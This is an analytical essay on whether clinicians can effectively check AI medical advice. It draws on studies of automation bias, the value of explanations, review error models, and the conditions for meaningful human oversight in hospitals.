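In *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (2026), the emergency physician Sam Ashoo divides checking AI treatment advice into three steps. The doctor first checks that the cited sources exist and contain what the program attributes to them. She then checks that the program interpreted them correctly, taking into account their limitations and the patients they excluded. Finally, she judges whether the conclusion follows from all the evidence and suits her patient. She can do the first check quickly, but the last may require her to work out the answer herself.

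To check a forecast, such as a patient's risk of developing sepsis tomorrow, a clinician has to rely mostly on the model's track record. No evidence available today can settle whether the patient will develop sepsis, and even tomorrow's outcome will reveal little about the accuracy of a single score. If a patient with a 30% risk stays well, the score may still have been right, and early antibiotics may have changed the outcome. The score can be tested only across a group, by checking whether about 30 in every 100 such patients developed sepsis.

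A finding that no human can see may still be easy to verify with another test. If an AI flags a heart tracing that looks normal to a cardiologist, she can order an ultrasound. Until she has the result, it may be impossible to explain the finding in terms she knows. *Stakeholder perspectives towards diagnostic artificial intelligence* found that clinicians were frustrated when a program disagreed with them and nobody could explain why. It quotes one researcher who said that AI diagnoses are "not based on anatomical features".

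### Whether explanation helps where inspection fails

An explanation adds least when the clinician can check the answer directly. For example, if a program marks a collapsed lung on an image and the radiologist sees the lung's edge there, the program's reason for marking it doesn't change that patient's treatment.

A clinician who cannot inspect an answer herself needs more help, but a reason for the answer may not provide it. A project at a Norwegian hospital found a partial solution. In *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?*, Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues (2026) followed the developers of a program that forecasts an infant's risk of cerebral palsy from a three-minute video. The developers expected clinicians to want to know how the program worked. But when the program gave an infant a 1% risk and the clinicians were slightly worried, one of them asked to see what it had detected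 in the video.

The developers responded with a graph of the predicted risk for each five-second window. For the next infant, the graph rose near the end. The clinicians replayed that part and noticed a clenched fist, but without other signs they considered it a coincidence. Later the program estimated another infant's risk at 76%, while the clinicians thought it was low. They watched the video again and formally assessed the infant's movements. They still saw no clear signs of cerebral palsy but decided to follow the child more closely.

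The graph did not explain any of the predictions, but it turned one forecast into several short video clips that an expert could judge for herself. The study covered only nine infants, though, and the clinicians compared the program's output with their own opinion, not with the eventual diagnosis. If the program had detected movements too subtle for them to recognise, they could have replayed the video and dismissed a correct warning.

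### Explanations as aids to verification

Fok and Weld argue more generally that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they help a person verify the AI's answer. Their standard is *complementary performance*, meaning that the person and the AI together do better than either alone.

The paper's main example is a maze. An AI says whether there is a way through, and a person must accept or reject the answer. Without an explanation, she can trust the AI or solve the maze herself. If the AI also draws a path, she can trace it and see whether it crosses a wall. This check can confirm that there is a way through but can't rule one out, because a bad path doesn't prove that no good one exists. The explanation she needs also depends on the question. If the AI has to say which of three exits is nearest, she needs the shortest path to each.

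Fok and Weld reviewed 29 experimental comparisons from earlier studies. They judged that the explanation let people verify the AI's answer in five of them, and in all five the person and the AI together outperformed either alone. In 21 of the others, the explanation did not allow verification, and the pair did not outperform its better member. In the remaining three, the pair did outperform both members, but so did pairs in which the person saw only the AI's answer and its confidence.

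This pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves after the results were known. The five successes involved mazes, trivia and reading questions. The one clearly medical task, choosing treatment for sepsis with a list of important readings, was among the failures. Complementary performance is also a demanding standard, since an explanation could help a nurse catch more errors without making the nurse and program together better than the program alone.

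Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested the idea more directly by varying the effort needed to check an answer. Across five maze experiments with 731 people, explanations reduced over-reliance when the maze was hard but not when it was easy. They also helped more when they were easier to follow, and people relied less on wrong answers when correct ones paid more. On this account, a heat map should do little to reduce over-reliance when a collapsed lung is obvious. Explanations should help most when the answer is hard to find but easy to confirm.

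**A marked image region** meets this condition if the finding is small, because the radiologist searches a few square centimetres instead of the whole film. As with the maze, the check is one-sided. A mark can lead her to a collapsed lung, but the absence of a mark does not rule one out. Marking regions is also becoming relevant for programs that write whole reports. The *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes one such program that links its answers to areas of the image, but calls the method exploratory and not yet validated.

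A quoted guideline passage lets a doctor check a claim without knowing how the program found it. The best evidence comes from law. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people who reviewed court cases with a tool that cited the relevant documents were more accurate and took 24% to 34% less time. They mostly checked whether the documents met set requirements, which resembles Ashoo's source check. But a guideline may recommend a drug in one paragraph and exclude patients with kidney failure in the next. Quoting only the first paragraph would prove that the recommendation exists, but not that it applies to a particular patient.

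A program could show which conditions its advice depends on. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) describes a system that does this when it matches patients to clinical trials. Its rationales list missing information and facts that would change the decision. Clinicians rated these rationales more useful than a competing system's, but the ratings do not establish that the clinicians caught more errors.

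A Shapley chart shows how much each reading contributed to a patient's score. A nurse can use it to check whether the readings are current and belong to the patient, and whether something absurd affected the score. If the readings are correct and the reasons sensible, she still doesn't know whether the patient will develop sepsis. Fok and Weld describe two ways this kind of check fails. A wrong answer can come with a plausible reason, so nothing alerts her to the error. A correct answer can also come with a bad reason, which may lead her to reject it, and even if she doesn't, she has to assess the patient from the beginning.

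Fok and Weld conclude that faithfulness matters less than verifiability for a single decision. This is true of the guideline passage but not of the Shapley chart, which is useful only because it shows what determined the score.

### When review reduces errors

Review can also introduce errors, because a clinician may overturn answers that were right. A simple model includes both effects. Let *e* be the share of AI outputs that are wrong, *d* the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects, and *f* the share of right outputs that she wrongly overturns. After review, the share of wrong answers is:

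final error = e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

The first part is the AI's errors she leaves in place, and the second is the errors she adds. To correct an output, she has to notice the error and find the right answer. If she notices half of the errors and fixes 80% of those, *d* is 0.4.

The figures below are illustrative, not measurements. They assume 1,000 cases and an AI that is wrong in 10% of them.

| Review | d | f | AI errors left | Errors added | Total errors |
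|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 100 | 0 | **100** |
| Without an explanation | 0.4 | 0.05 | 60 | 45 | **105** |
| With an explanation that aids verification | 0.6 | 0.05 | 40 | 45 | **85** |
| With a persuasive explanation | 0.2 | 0.02 | 80 | 18 | **98** |

Without an explanation, the reviewer corrects 40 errors but adds 45, leaving five more than if she hadn't reviewed the outputs. An explanation that helps her find more errors makes her review worthwhile.

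The persuasive explanation makes her more willing to agree with every output. *Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model* (2024) reports a similar effect among radiologists judging lung nodules. Explanations raised their accuracy when the model was right but could mislead them when it was wrong. In the table, total errors fall from 105 to 98, so the explanation would look like a success in a study that measured only overall accuracy, even though the reviewer now corrects half as many of the AI's errors.

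*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) treats oversight as signal detection, which distinguishes between a person's ability to tell wrong outputs from right ones and her readiness to object to any output. An explanation that aids verification improves that ability, while a persuasive one mainly makes her less ready to object.

Review reduces errors if the final error is below *e*:

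e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f < e

Subtracting e(1 − d) from both sides leaves (1 − e)f < ed, or:

d / f > (1 − e) / e

When the AI is wrong 10% of the time, review reduces errors only if the reviewer is more than nine times as likely to correct a wrong output as to overturn a right one. Without an explanation, she is only eight times as likely. Review breaks even when the AI's error rate is f / (d + f), where d is the probability that she corrects a wrong output and f is the probability that she overturns a right one. For her, without an explanation, that rate is about 11%, and review adds errors whenever the AI's error rate is lower.

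In the next table, each reviewer's *d* and *f* stay fixed and only the AI's accuracy changes. Each entry is the rounded number of errors left in 1,000 cases.

| AI errors before review | No explanation | Explanation that aids verification | Persuasive explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 160 | 120 | 176 |
| 100 | 105 | 85 | 98 |
| 50 | 78 | 68 | 59 |
| 10 | 56 | 54 | 28 |

With only ten AI errors, every kind of review does harm, and most of the remaining errors are the reviewer's own. Catching more AI errors would barely help. To break even with a *d* of 0.4, the reviewer could overturn no more than about four per thousand correct outputs. An explanation might then be most useful if it gave her a good reason to keep a correct answer.

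In practice *d* and *f* would probably change too. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), people missed a larger share of targets as targets became rarer, and raised fewer false alarms. If the same happens with AI errors, reviewers of a very accurate program will add fewer mistakes of their own but also catch a smaller share of the program's. Paying them for accuracy may not solve this. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves that if pay depends only on accuracy, the cost of keeping reviewers attentive grows without limit as the AI approaches perfect accuracy.

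Some models of oversight leave out cases where a person overturns a correct answer. In *Delegation and Verification under AI* (2026), Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi assume that a worker redoes a task only after detecting a real error, so checking can never make the result worse. That may be reasonable for a mark on a film, where the evidence is visible, but it is a poor assumption for a sepsis score, because a nurse may dismiss a correct score when the patient looks well.

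The totals also count every error equally. Suppose an uncaught AI error does *k* times as much harm as a wrongly overturned answer. Review then reduces harm if ked > (1 − e)f. Without an explanation, review meets this condition once *k* exceeds about 1.1 if the AI is wrong 10% of the time, but *k* must exceed about 12 if the AI is wrong 1% of the time. The weighting also changes how the persuasive explanation compares with no explanation. In the 10% example, the persuasive explanation does more harm once *k* exceeds 1.35.

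### The cost of checking

At five minutes a case, reviewing 1,000 outputs takes about 83 hours. With the explanation that aids verification, this prevents 15 errors overall, or one for every five and a half hours of work. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a rule that review is worthwhile if the reduction in the error rate, multiplied by the loss from an error, exceeds the cost of one review. Here the error rate falls by 1.5 percentage points, so the loss from an error must be at least 67 times the cost of a review. By this rule, review is easily justified to catch a missed collapsed lung, but not to catch an awkward phrase in a summary.

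The problem is worse when a full check repeats the work the AI was meant to save. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), three physicians reviewed 24 AI-drafted reports on patients with chronic diseases. They changed only about 8% of the text and found no safety-critical problems, but they did not rate the drafts as saving time compared with writing the reports themselves, because they felt responsible for verifying everything. The pilot was very small, and this result is based on the physicians' ratings rather than measured time.

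In *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models*, Verma, Alsentzer and colleagues (2025) timed eight physicians answering questions about patients' heart failure, with or without an AI summary that had references to the original notes. The physicians averaged 9.45 minutes with the summary and 10.30 without it, a difference that could easily be chance, and accuracy was about the same. Physicians who used the summary more finished sooner. But they answered 69.5% of the questions from the summary alone, so part of any time saved probably came from not checking the chart.

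Checking for omissions takes the most time, because the clinician has to read the source. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, clinicians needed a median of seven minutes to read a simulated patient record before summarising it. A reviewer would have to do the same reading to be sure that an AI summary had left nothing out. Ashoo similarly questions how much work AI treatment advice saves if a doctor must read the studies and reach her own conclusion.

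In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) models how much checking is worthwhile. Suppose that finding an error takes five minutes on average, fixing it takes ten, and a missed error takes up ten hours later. Checking saves time only if more than about 0.85% of drafts are wrong. Above that threshold, a person who knows the true error rate checks a more accurate AI less, so a more accurate AI saves time but does not reduce the number of missed errors. Making errors easier to find does reduce that number, which supports Fok and Weld's view. Someone who overestimates the AI's accuracy works faster but misses more errors.

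The threshold is of little use to a hospital that doesn't know the program's error rate. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.85%, the hospital would have to check 352 drafts and find no errors. Clinicians can therefore rely on a track record to skip checks only if someone has already compared many earlier outputs with the evidence.

Hospitals could also check selectively. *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko, 2026) recommends verifying clinically critical findings instead of rechecking everything. A program's confidence could help choose which outputs to check. Suppose that 70 of the 100 errors in the earlier example fall among the 200 outputs with the lowest confidence. If the reviewer without an explanation checks only those 200, she leaves 42 of the 70 errors uncorrected and adds about 7 new ones. Including the 30 errors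 in the unchecked outputs, about 79 remain, compared with 85 when she had a helpful explanation, and she does a fifth of the reviews.

The result depends on how well confidence separates right outputs from wrong ones, and a hospital would have to test that on its own patients. It would also have to accept that 800 outputs reach patients without a clinician's judgement. Utah's draft law would not count this as meaningful review, even though reviewing all 1,000 outputs would leave more errors.

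## How well clinicians catch AI errors

Researchers usually estimate how often clinicians correct wrong AI outputs and overturn right ones by giving clinicians outputs with known errors and recording what they do.

### Errors in diagnostic advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a trial published in NEJM AI in April 2026, tested 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had taken a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictional patients from short written vignettes. They could consult ordinary medical references and advice from GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024.

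The researchers randomly chose half of the physicians to receive the advice as GPT-4o wrote it. For the other half, they put deliberate errors into the advice on three of the six patients. Three other physicians, who didn't know which group each answer came from, scored the diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps.

Physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. Physicians given error-free advice ranked the correct diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those given flawed advice.

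These averages include the three patients for whom both groups received sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those patients, the physicians given flawed advice correctly diagnosed about 62% of the other patients. Some of these physicians may not have seen the errors, since NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT.

The trial shows that physicians trained in AI remain vulnerable to automation bias. Every participant had taken the course, so the trial can't support Ashoo's conclusion that training made no difference. It also had no group working without AI, so it is unclear whether flawed advice was worse than no advice.

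### Hallucinations and faulty messages

A hallucination is false content that a language model presents as fact. According to Ashoo, in a September 2026 study in npj Digital Medicine, junior clinicians in simulated patient encounters were asked to find hallucinations in medical information from GPT-4o. They found only 15.8% of the hallucinations, and 13% of the clinicians found none. They did no better when the clinical stakes were higher, so a hospital can't assume that staff will look harder when a mistake would be more dangerous. More experienced doctors might find more hallucinations.

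In *Integrating AI into clinical education*, Zhou, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2025) analysed 137 of the 142 questionnaires they collected from general practice trainees at four centres in China. The trainees judged GPT-4o's answers and explanations for medical exam questions as correct, incorrect or uncertain. Half of the items contained an error. The typical trainee recognised 86% of the correct items, but accepted 74% of the wrong ones and rejected 26%.

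The trainees could not look anything up, and about a third had never used AI, so a doctor with references might do better. The researchers also excluded five questionnaires "with all correct answers". This made the group look slightly worse than it was if those five trainees judged every item correctly, or slightly better if they just ticked "correct" every time.

GPT-4o got 74 of the 386 exam questions (19%) wrong. If trainees reviewed 1,000 such answers at the same rates, they would reject about 50 of the 192 wrong ones and fail to approve about 113 of the 808 right ones. Their review could add more errors than it removed unless they rechecked the answers they doubted before acting on those doubts.

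Fully qualified doctors also miss errors in routine work. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues in which 20 primary care physicians edited AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages. Four of the drafts contained factual errors or harmful omissions. On average, the physicians missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one addressed all four. Yet 90% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were trustworthy.

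epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) adds that the physicians sent between 35% and 45% of the faulty drafts without any edits. So in roughly a quarter of cases, a physician changed the draft and still left the error in place. A hospital that measured oversight by how often staff edit AI drafts would therefore overestimate how many errors they catch.

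Even this level of review has some value. Mass General Brigham's *Pitfalls and Opportunities for Generative AI in Patient Messaging Systems* reports on an earlier study in which radiation oncologists judged that 7.1% of GPT-4's replies could put the patient at risk if left unedited, and that 0.6% could pose a risk of death. A physician who caught a third of the risky replies would stop about 24 in every 1,000 messages and miss about 47.

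### Mammograms and heart tracings

A 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, suggests that clinicians can miss AI errors about images even with the evidence in front of them. Such errors might still be easier to catch than those where the clinician can't see the evidence.

Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category on the BI-RADS scale, which grades how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to establish trust. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

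| Radiologists' experience | Correct rating when the suggestion was right | Correct rating when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was wrong. Assigning a BI-RADS category takes some judgement, so a suggestion may influence radiologists more in that task than when they look for the edge of a collapsed lung.

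Clinicians did much better in an older study of electrocardiograms that *Black Box Warning* cites. They accepted a computer's wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in only a quarter of cases. Their review presumably protected most of the patients, although 10% received unnecessary drugs. Doctors learn as students what atrial fibrillation looks like on a tracing, which may explain why they caught so many of these errors.

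Specialist knowledge also seems to help clinicians catch AI errors about skin lesions. Zhou and colleagues cite a pilot study in which most general practitioners failed to reject wrong AI advice about a lesion, but those with knowledge of dermatology did better.

### When clinicians reject correct advice

Clinicians sometimes ignore an AI that is right. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a randomised trial, a language model checked what clinicians had documented and raised a red alert if it classified anything as incorrect or harmful. The clinician then had to decide whether to accept the correction.

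An expert panel reviewed 1,000 of these alerts and rated 918 as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. Because only 82 alerts received lower ratings, clinicians must have ignored at least 150 that the panel considered sound.

The panel judged the clinicians' decisions unjustified in 716 cases. It may have been too harsh, because a clinician can learn something from a patient and not write it down, and advice can be safe without being necessary. But such cases can't easily explain a number this large.

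Medical Economics attributes this kind of behaviour to algorithm aversion, the tendency to override a program's advice even after learning that it is more accurate than people. About three-quarters of studies on the topic have found it, and the effect is strongest among highly trained experts. The magazine also cites a 2025 review, covering 52 clinical studies, which found that teams of physicians and AI did no better than the AI alone.

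Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) found a similar result in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, a trial that gave 50 physicians up to six vignettes and let half of them use GPT-4 as well as ordinary resources. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that the physicians with GPT-4 had a median score of 76% and the others 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. The physicians with GPT-4 may have rejected good suggestions or not asked for them in a useful way.

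These results come from tests, and clinicians may treat AI differently at work. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* offers some evidence from a trial in real clinics, where some patients used a chatbot called PreA to prepare for their appointments. The researchers compared physicians' notes on these patients with notes on patients who had not used it. A statistical classifier could not reliably tell the two sets of notes apart, and the diagnoses, tests and treatments did not differ significantly.

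The physicians evidently didn't just copy what the PreA chatbot wrote. But this doesn't show whether they would have caught its errors, because a physician who checked every line of its report could have written the same notes as one who never opened it.

### How better models change the problem

Most of these experiments used GPT-4o or older systems, and newer models make fewer errors on many tasks. *Benchmarking publicly accessible large language models for English-language patient-facing acute pancreatitis information* assessed 24 responses from each of five models. GPT-5.4 Thinking made no factual errors, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3 each made errors in one response, and DeepSeek-V3.2 made errors in nine. No error posed more than a low risk to patients. However, a model that makes no errors in 24 responses could have a true error rate of up to about 12%, and writing patient information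 is easier than diagnosing patients.

By contrast, half of the items in the exam study were wrong, and so was the advice on half of the patients in the NEJM AI trial's second group. Dratsch and colleagues gave wrong suggestions for 30% of the later mammograms. Researchers need many errors to measure detection in a short session, but clinicians who see errors that often have more reason to stay alert. These studies may therefore overstate how many errors clinicians would catch at work.

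Even older models could produce long stretches of text without a serious mistake. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites a study of almost 13,000 sentences connected with AI-written clinical notes. The researchers found hallucinations at a rate of 1.47% and considered 44% of them significant. At those rates, a doctor would read about 155 sentences for every significant hallucination.

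The remaining errors may also be harder to recognise. Tools that search the literature rarely invent references now, so a larger share of their errors could be plausible conclusions that don't suit the patient. This is an inference from how the tools have improved, and it needs testing.

Patients would still be safer overall with a more accurate model, even if reviewers caught a smaller share of its errors. If a model is wrong in 19% of cases and reviewers catch 26% of its errors, about 141 errors remain in 1,000 cases. If it is wrong in 1% of cases and they catch only 5% of its errors, fewer than ten remain. But reviewers would then catch only one error in every 2,000 cases instead of about 99, which weakens the case for checking every output.

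A more recent trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a way to direct physicians' attention to likely errors. In the trial, 72 AI-trained physicians worked through six vignettes with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained deliberate errors in three of the vignettes. Some physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a coloured traffic light and an accuracy rating averaged from the judgements of three different language models.

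Physicians who saw two kinds of warning with ChatGPT's advice scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw only the advice, although the benefit could be from about 1 to 14 points. The trial tested both warnings together, so it is unclear which one helped. Neither explained how ChatGPT had reached its advice. Physicians can therefore review advice better even without an explanation if they have another signal of when to be suspicious.

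### Four conditions for effective review

In a 2026 commentary summarised in Duke Health's *Comment*, Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen argue that involving a clinician is not enough for meaningful oversight. They name four conditions: knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge them, and the practical ability to intervene. The table applies these conditions to the nurse with the sepsis score and shows what an explanation of the score could add.

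| Condition | What the nurse needs | What an explanation could add |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | To know which patients the program tends to misjudge | Which readings affected this score, but not how often the program is wrong |
| Time | To be able to examine the patient before she acts | Some time saved if it points to a reading she can check, or time lost if she has to puzzle over it |
| Authority | To be allowed to disregard the score | Reasons she can give a senior doctor, but no permission |
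| Ability to intervene | A way to cancel the alert or the order | Nothing |

An explanation could supply part of the knowledge clinicians need to catch AI errors and might save some time, but the rest has to come from transparency. The hospital has to provide the other conditions through staffing, rules and software design.

Time pressure is a problem even in simple tasks such as writing to patients. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes an analysis of 146,000 online conversations between patients and primary care physicians. As its title indicates, correcting a bad draft can use up the time the AI was supposed to save, which gives a hurried physician a reason to send the draft uncorrected.

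Clinicians who are free to override an AI tool may still find it safer for themselves to accept its output. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026), an analysis in the BMJ, gives the example of a specialist who sees a harmless thyroid cyst on ultrasound, while an AI tool flags it as probably cancer. If she accepts the output, the patient may undergo an unnecessary biopsy. If she overrides it, she has to document and justify her decision, and she may be liable if the tool turns out to be right.

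Whether clinicians can intervene in practice also depends on whether anyone has planned for them to disagree with the AI's output. *Translating Real-World Safety and Implementation Gaps* examined two AI deployments in Britain's National Health Service. Recurring problems included unclear procedures for escalating these disagreements and too few criteria set in advance for stopping the system.

The four conditions may be necessary but not sufficient. The physicians in the NEJM AI trial had training, more than twelve minutes per patient and complete freedom to ignore the AI's advice, but its errors still lowered their scores. They knew about language models in general but had no indication of which advice was wrong. An explanation might provide that indication, but only experiments that compare clinicians with and without explanations can show whether it does.

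### Building review into the work

Google researchers have tried to design the physician's review into the system from the start. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, built g-AMIE, a program based on the model Gemini 2.0 Flash. It works as follows:

1. g-AMIE asks the patient about her symptoms and medical history in a text chat. A second AI agent checks each reply and removes any diagnosis or treatment advice meant for that patient.
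2. g-AMIE writes a structured note with its findings, possible diagnoses and a plan, and drafts a message to the patient.
3. A primary care physician later reviews both on one screen, next to the full transcript of the chat. She can edit every part of the note.
4. She either approves the message or arranges a follow-up consultation. The patient receives no individual advice until she has decided.

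g-AMIE's design helps with several of the four conditions. The physician reviews the case when she has time, instead of during a live conversation, and nothing reaches the patient unless she acts. The transcript lets her check whether the patient said what the note reports, though it doesn't explain how g-AMIE chose a diagnosis.

The researchers tested g-AMIE on 60 simulated cases with actors as patients. They compared it with a group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants, and with a group of primary care physicians with less than five years' independent experience. g-AMIE and both groups had to collect the history without giving individual advice, and more experienced physicians reviewed their work. Cases that g-AMIE had prepared led to better final decisions than cases from either human group. Reviewing g-AMIE's cases also took less time than physicians had needed for full consultations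 in earlier research.

The comparison was somewhat unfair to the human groups because clinicians don't normally take a history under these restrictions, and the researchers acknowledge that the study probably underestimates the clinicians. The study also compared different sources of drafts, all reviewed by a physician, so the better decisions may come from g-AMIE's better drafts rather than from physicians catching more of its mistakes. The reviewing physician also can't use the transcript to find the answer to a question that g-AMIE never asked.

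### Loss of skill and oversight after launch

A clinician who relies on AI for years may become a worse reviewer. Medical Economics reports that this has already happened to endoscopists, the doctors who examine the bowel with a camera, after they began using AI during colonoscopies.

Reliance on AI matters most for checks that depend on the clinician's own skill at reading a test. The electrocardiogram readers could reject a wrong diagnosis because they knew what the right one looked like. A doctor who has always worked with the AI's reading might never learn to do this, and would then find explanations written for experts less useful. Hospitals could have staff read some cases without AI, but they would lose some of the time it saves.

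Programs can also deteriorate after launch, for instance when a hospital's patients or equipment change. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) reviewed studies of how clinical AI performs and how hospitals oversee it after development. The review included only 18 studies, few of which monitored a program in live use. The live evidence came mainly from wealthy countries and from radiology. Monitoring was more useful when a hospital had already decided who would act on a warning and how.

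*AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies of AI deployments, none of which reported a formal arrangement for clinicians to keep overseeing the system after launch. Yesil's conclusion that oversight disappears once the software goes live is too strong, because a hospital may have such an arrangement without mentioning it in a paper. But when the two NHS deployments started, their plans for monitoring and stopping the AI were less complete than their arrangements for procurement and data governance.

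Case-by-case review can't easily replace this monitoring. If a program's error rate slowly rises from 2% to 4%, a doctor who sees 20 outputs a week would encounter about four errors every five weeks instead of two, and she would notice only some of them.

### Whether oversight rules give false assurance

In 2022 the legal and technology scholar Ben Green argued that people are often unable to provide the oversight that policies on government algorithms require of them. He argued that these policies also make it easier to adopt faulty algorithms, because people assume the overseer will catch mistakes, and that they shift blame from those who chose the algorithm to those who operate it.

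Abulibdeh (2026), in *Who's really in the loop?*, calls the human in the loop a symbolic reassurance, partly because clinicians' working constraints prevent them from questioning outputs properly. She adds that a single reviewer may miss harms to particular groups of patients. Toro-Tobon objects that relying on a human in the loop moves responsibility for safety from developers to doctors. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) reports that the law professor Nicholson Price wants policymakers to rely less on individual clinicians.

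Clinician review could harm patients if it falsely assures a regulator that a less accurate program is safe. Suppose a regulator would normally allow an error rate of no more than 5%, but accepts 10% because a clinician will review every output. If the clinician catches a third of the errors, about 67 remain in every 1,000 cases, compared with at most 50 under the stricter standard with no review.

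One reply is that this argument applies only to bad oversight. Gaube and colleagues accept that poorly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do it. They therefore define oversight as effective when it reduces how often harm occurs and how severe it is. They also divide the work among several people, as in their example of the head scans. Van de Sande and his co-authors similarly want hospitals to plan for oversight from when they buy a system until they retire it.

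This answers Green only if hospitals meet the conditions. *Beyond Automation* warns that if reviewers lack the time, authority, training or information to challenge an output, a process with a human in the loop can still be led by the machine in practice. Green proposed requiring organisations to show, before they adopt an algorithm, that evidence supports their planned form of oversight. This requirement is compatible with Gaube and colleagues' definition and stricter than requiring only that someone review the output.

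Imperfect review is better than none if the program would be the same either way and clinicians rarely overturn correct outputs. This doesn't hold if a regulator or hospital accepts a worse program because it expects clinicians to review the outputs.

Green's objection also challenges the view that a clinician's review can make up for a missing explanation. That view is plausible for wrong diagnoses of atrial fibrillation, most of which clinicians rejected, but much less so for hallucinations if junior clinicians find fewer than one in six. A hospital could test this before launch by giving its own staff past cases, some with deliberate errors, and counting how many errors they correct and how many right answers they overturn.

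## Whether explanations improve clinicians' decisions

The most useful experiments on explanations report clinicians' accuracy separately for correct and incorrect AI advice, because a persuasive explanation can raise average accuracy while leading clinicians to accept more of the AI's errors. They also measure how much clinicians trust the AI and how long they take to decide.

*The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, by Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is what a clinician does with the AI's advice. Under-reliance means rejecting that advice when it is right.

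### Experiments up to 2024

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published the best-known experiment in JAMA in December 2023. They gave 457 US hospital clinicians short descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including a chest X-ray, and asked them to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. The AI advice came from either ordinary models or models that the researchers had deliberately biased, such as one that tended to predict pneumonia for patients aged 80 or older. About half of the clinicians also saw a heat map with each prediction.

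Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. The table shows how many percentage points the advice added or took away.

| Source of the advice | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With the biased models, the heat maps recovered only about two of the eleven points that clinicians had lost. The true effect could be anything from a loss of about three points to a gain of about seven, so the recovery could be chance, but the experiment doesn't prove that heat maps are useless. Still, this was a good opportunity for heat maps to help, because a model that relies on age may highlight bone instead of lung.

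*An Exploratory Study*, a paper on AI and urology images that cites this experiment, recommends testing models on subgroups of patients. Such tests would quickly reveal a model that diagnoses pneumonia in most 80-year-olds.

In a 2024 study in the journal Radiology, Drew Prinster and colleagues asked 220 physicians, most of them radiologists, to read chest X-rays with AI advice and one of two kinds of explanation. A "local" explanation marked the part of the X-ray that supported the advice, while a "global" one showed a typical X-ray of the same condition for comparison. When the advice was right, physicians were correct 92.8% of the time with local explanations and 85.3% with global ones. When the advice was wrong, they were correct 23.6% and 26.1% of the time, respectively. Local explanations also reduced the time physicians spent considering the advice.

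The marked region made physicians faster and better at using correct advice, but no better at rejecting wrong advice. Every physician saw some kind of explanation, so the experiment can't show whether either kind was better than none.

In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) tested a more specific explanation. Their program names features that dermatologists already use to recognise melanoma, such as grey patterns or white lines, and outlines them on the image. The researchers asked 116 clinicians to distinguish melanomas from harmless moles, first alone, then with the program's diagnosis, and finally with the diagnosis and the explanation.

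Clinicians' average accuracy rose from 66.2% to 72.3% when they saw the program's diagnosis, and then to 73.2% when they also saw its explanation. The second increase could easily be due to chance or practice, since everyone went through the three phases in the same order. Clinicians agreed with 63% of the program's wrong diagnoses without an explanation and 67.9% with one. That increase could also be due to chance, but either way the result isn't evidence that the explanation helped them catch errors.

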